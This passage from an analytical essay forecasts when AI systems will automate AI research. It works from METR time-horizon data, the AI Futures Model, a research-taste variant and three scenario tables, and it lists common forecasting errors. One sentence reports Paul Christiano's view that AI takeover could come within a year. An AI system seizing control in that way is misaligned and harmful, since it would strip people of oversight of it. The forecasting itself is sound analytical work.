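The first date moves later when the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because acceleration grows more slowly in simulations that match both figures than it typically does in those that match only the November figure.

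The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on information from one company and two use versions of the same model. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their uplift, or if METR's figure is too high, that one error makes several of these dates too early.

Forecasters also have to decide how far one surprising measurement should move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster fully trusted the old model, which gave a 4% chance that the acceleration was 1.7 or more, and believed METR would report such a high estimate 80% of the time if that were true and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance would then rise to 25%. Lifland and colleagues instead take METR's estimate roughly at face value and conclude that their model was wrong. They're probably right to distrust a model that had needed so many corrections, but they hadn't reached a firm conclusion about what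 was wrong with it.

Cotra faced a similar choice in early 2026 and, after the strong result for Claude Opus 4.6, raised the forecast for the year-end time horizon from 24 hours to over 100. In November, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about 40 hours on METR's longer suite. That is closer to Cotra's original forecast, although the tests differ and the year wasn't over.

### One slow kind of judgment

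The AI Futures Model treats research taste as one skill. A variant by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, splits it into "transfer" and "validity". Transfer is the share of a small experiment's gain that remains in a large model. Validity is how well the measured gain matches what people wanted, such as a model that is more useful or more original.

A company eventually trains the large model and sees whether the gain transferred, so AI can learn from the result, but there is no quick way to check validity. For each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the variant therefore has AI's taste for transfer improve by 3 standard deviations, as in the AI Futures Model, but its taste for validity by only 0.5. Under these assumptions, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. If both improve by 3 standard deviations, it arrives in June 2027, a month before the AI Futures Project's own median.

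A sixfold difference in the rate delays TED-AI by only 20 months because the rate is measured per year of progress at the 2025 pace, and the fast skills accelerate progress beyond that pace. At 0.5 standard deviations a year, gaining one standard deviation takes two years at the 2025 pace but six months at four times that pace.

Nobody has measured the 0.5. The TasteVal and TASTE results suggest that different parts of taste are at different levels, but they don't give a growth rate for the weaker part. The variant is still probably the most useful of these forecasts for thinking about uneven performance, because it changes one assumption and shows how far the date moves.

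### Longer forecasts

In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would make AI better than any human expert before 2029.

In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu ask how many core abilities AI needs before it can transform the economy, and how many it has gained in the past 10 or 15 years. AI companies increased compute by nine or ten orders of magnitude in a decade, and each part of that increase brought some new ability, starting with playing complex games. If several abilities are still missing, AI may need another increase of that size.

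At the 2.6-fold yearly growth in METR's simpler model, another billionfold increase in compute would take about 22 years. If better software counts too, and effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, it would take about eight. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether algorithms can replace chips, and also on how one counts abilities. It seems stronger against early TED-AI than against early SAR, because AI research needs only some of the abilities that the whole economy needs.

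Others have moved the opposite way. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year. Mowshowitz also found many skeptics.

### Turning a gap into a delay

A forecaster can build a simpler forecast from the time-horizon data. Suppose that agents' horizon on real work is $G$ times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that both double every $d$ months. Real work then reaches any given horizon later than METR's tasks do, by

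$$\text{delay} = d \times \log_2 G$$

The 33-fold gap that Naam calculated is five doublings, or a lag of 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. At the recent pace, AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month on METR's tasks in about June 2027 and, with that lag, on real work around the end of 2028.

The delay is longer if real work improves more slowly. If its horizon doubles every 7.2 months, the gap keeps growing while the horizon on METR's tasks rises to one month. By June 2027 the gap would be about 67-fold, or just over six doublings, so the delay would be 44 months and the date would be early 2031. Multiplying the same five doublings by 7.2 would give only 36 months, because it leaves out the growth in the gap.

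The forecaster should use separate gaps and doubling times for different kinds of work where data exist. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* points out that agents do best when they can build software piece by piece. Work that needs clever ideas, heavy use of algorithms or many machines running together is harder to do that way. A lot of the work on training software involves many machines running together.

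### Three cases

The table below forecasts when agents will be able to succeed half the time on long jobs of the kind researchers already give them, a milestone on the way to SAR. The forecast starts from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon in November 2026.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between METR's tasks and real work | 6-fold | 18-fold | 33-fold |
| Horizon required on real work | 80 hours | 333 hours | 1,000 hours |
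| Doubling time on real work | 3.6 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| Doublings needed | 3.6 | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| Date | December 2027 | November 2029 | July 2032 |

The gap is 33 between 80% horizons and 18 between 50% horizons. It is 6 after adjusting for impossible requests and for METR's use of people who are new to each task.

Two of the values for the required horizon, 80 hours and 333 hours, come from Cotra's argument about long projects. People usually split a year-long project into pieces that take a few weeks, so a team of agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might be able to manage a project of any length. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project well might itself take two months, or 333 hours. The slow case uses Lifland's value of six months.

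METR's recent figure for the doubling time is 3.6 months, and the five-month figure comes from OpenAI's internal tasks. The slow case returns to the historical doubling time of about 210 days given in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025).

To find out which assumption matters most, the forecaster can start from the middle case and change one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Date with the fast value | Date with the slow value | Difference |
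|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | March 2029 | April 2030 | 12 months |
| Required horizon | January 2029 | July 2030 | 18 months |
| Doubling time | January 2029 | February 2031 | 25 months |

The doubling time affects the forecast date most, because it is multiplied by the number of doublings remaining. The size of the gap affects the date least, although it gets most of the attention in arguments about benchmarks. With a 20-month doubling time, which METR measured for self-driving, the middle case would give a date of late 2038, close to Erdil's median. A forecaster could therefore accept the middle case's other assumptions and still agree with Erdil, if they expect one necessary kind of work to improve that slowly.

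The three cases leave out further acceleration. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the middle date moves from November 2029 to February 2029. Given METR's findings at Anthropic, acceleration like this seems more likely than a constant rate, so the middle case is probably a little late for this milestone.

SAR itself would come later if AI is worse at setting priorities than at the work researchers delegate. A company reaches SAR only when AI can do every necessary kind of work, so the forecast should use the latest of the dates for each kind, not their average. For example, if the horizon for setting priorities is a quarter as long as the horizon for delegated work and grows at the same rate, SAR comes two doublings later, which is September 2030 in the middle case. The fourfold gap is invented because nobody has measured a horizon for setting priorities, so a forecaster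 should widen the range for SAR.

### Mistakes that move the date

A forecaster can easily count the same gap twice. OpenAI's internal tasks already include large codebases, vague requests and missing context. If a forecaster uses the gap between those tasks and METR's, then adds months from the *AI 2027* list for the same difficulties, the forecast will be too late. The FutureSearch forecasters noted in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that there is also some overlap within the list, because crossing each of the other gaps also requires longer time horizons.

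A forecast can also count the speedup from AI twice, which makes the predicted date too early. If the 3.6-month doubling time already reflects AI's help, dividing it by 1.7 counts that help again. In 2026, the AI Futures Project found this kind of error in its own model, which had treated the current rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI.

In the equal-rate example, AI still reaches every milestone on real work, 18 months later, even though the 33-fold gap never closes. Some forecasters wrongly treat such a lag as a permanent barrier.

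Adding up medians underestimates the total when the estimates are skewed toward long times. Lifland's median for working without tests was 6 months, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months. If the estimate follows the lognormal distribution used in the simulation, its mean is about 21 months. Simulating the whole distribution avoids this problem.

Readers can also easily make the mistake of comparing dates for different milestones, or one forecast's most likely year with another's median. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone using its forecast to predict the actual date has to allow for regulation, voluntary pauses and accidents themselves.

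### What should change the forecast

In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed what would change the forecast. Benchmark trends, especially time horizons, came first, followed by reliable measurements of coding uplift, AI revenue growth, and how much models gain from working longer on a task. Writing such a list before the results arrive makes them harder to explain away.

The most useful number for choosing among the three cases above would be the next horizon on real work at OpenAI, since it bears directly on the doubling time. The implied 50% horizon was 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026. By April 2027 it should be about 7 hours at the fast case's rate, 5 at the middle rate and 4 at the slow rate. Those values are close together, and the mix of tasks may change again, so one update can't establish which case is right. By October 2027 the values would be about 22, 12 and 7 hours, which should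 be far enough apart to rule out at least one case.

Several other results would justify moving the date:

- METR or another outside group repeats the Anthropic assessment at a second company. An acceleration near 1.2 would undercut much of the case for SAR in 2027, and one near 2 would make it considerably stronger.
- Models improve on judging research proposals as quickly as on coding for two or three releases in a row. The assumption of 0.5 standard deviations a year would then be too low.
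- Anthropic begins to rate a growing share of its own research as fully autonomous, including decisions about what to scale up.
- Agents' success on long internal tasks stops rising while their benchmark horizons keep growing. That would favor the slow case, even if the headline trend looked as fast as ever.
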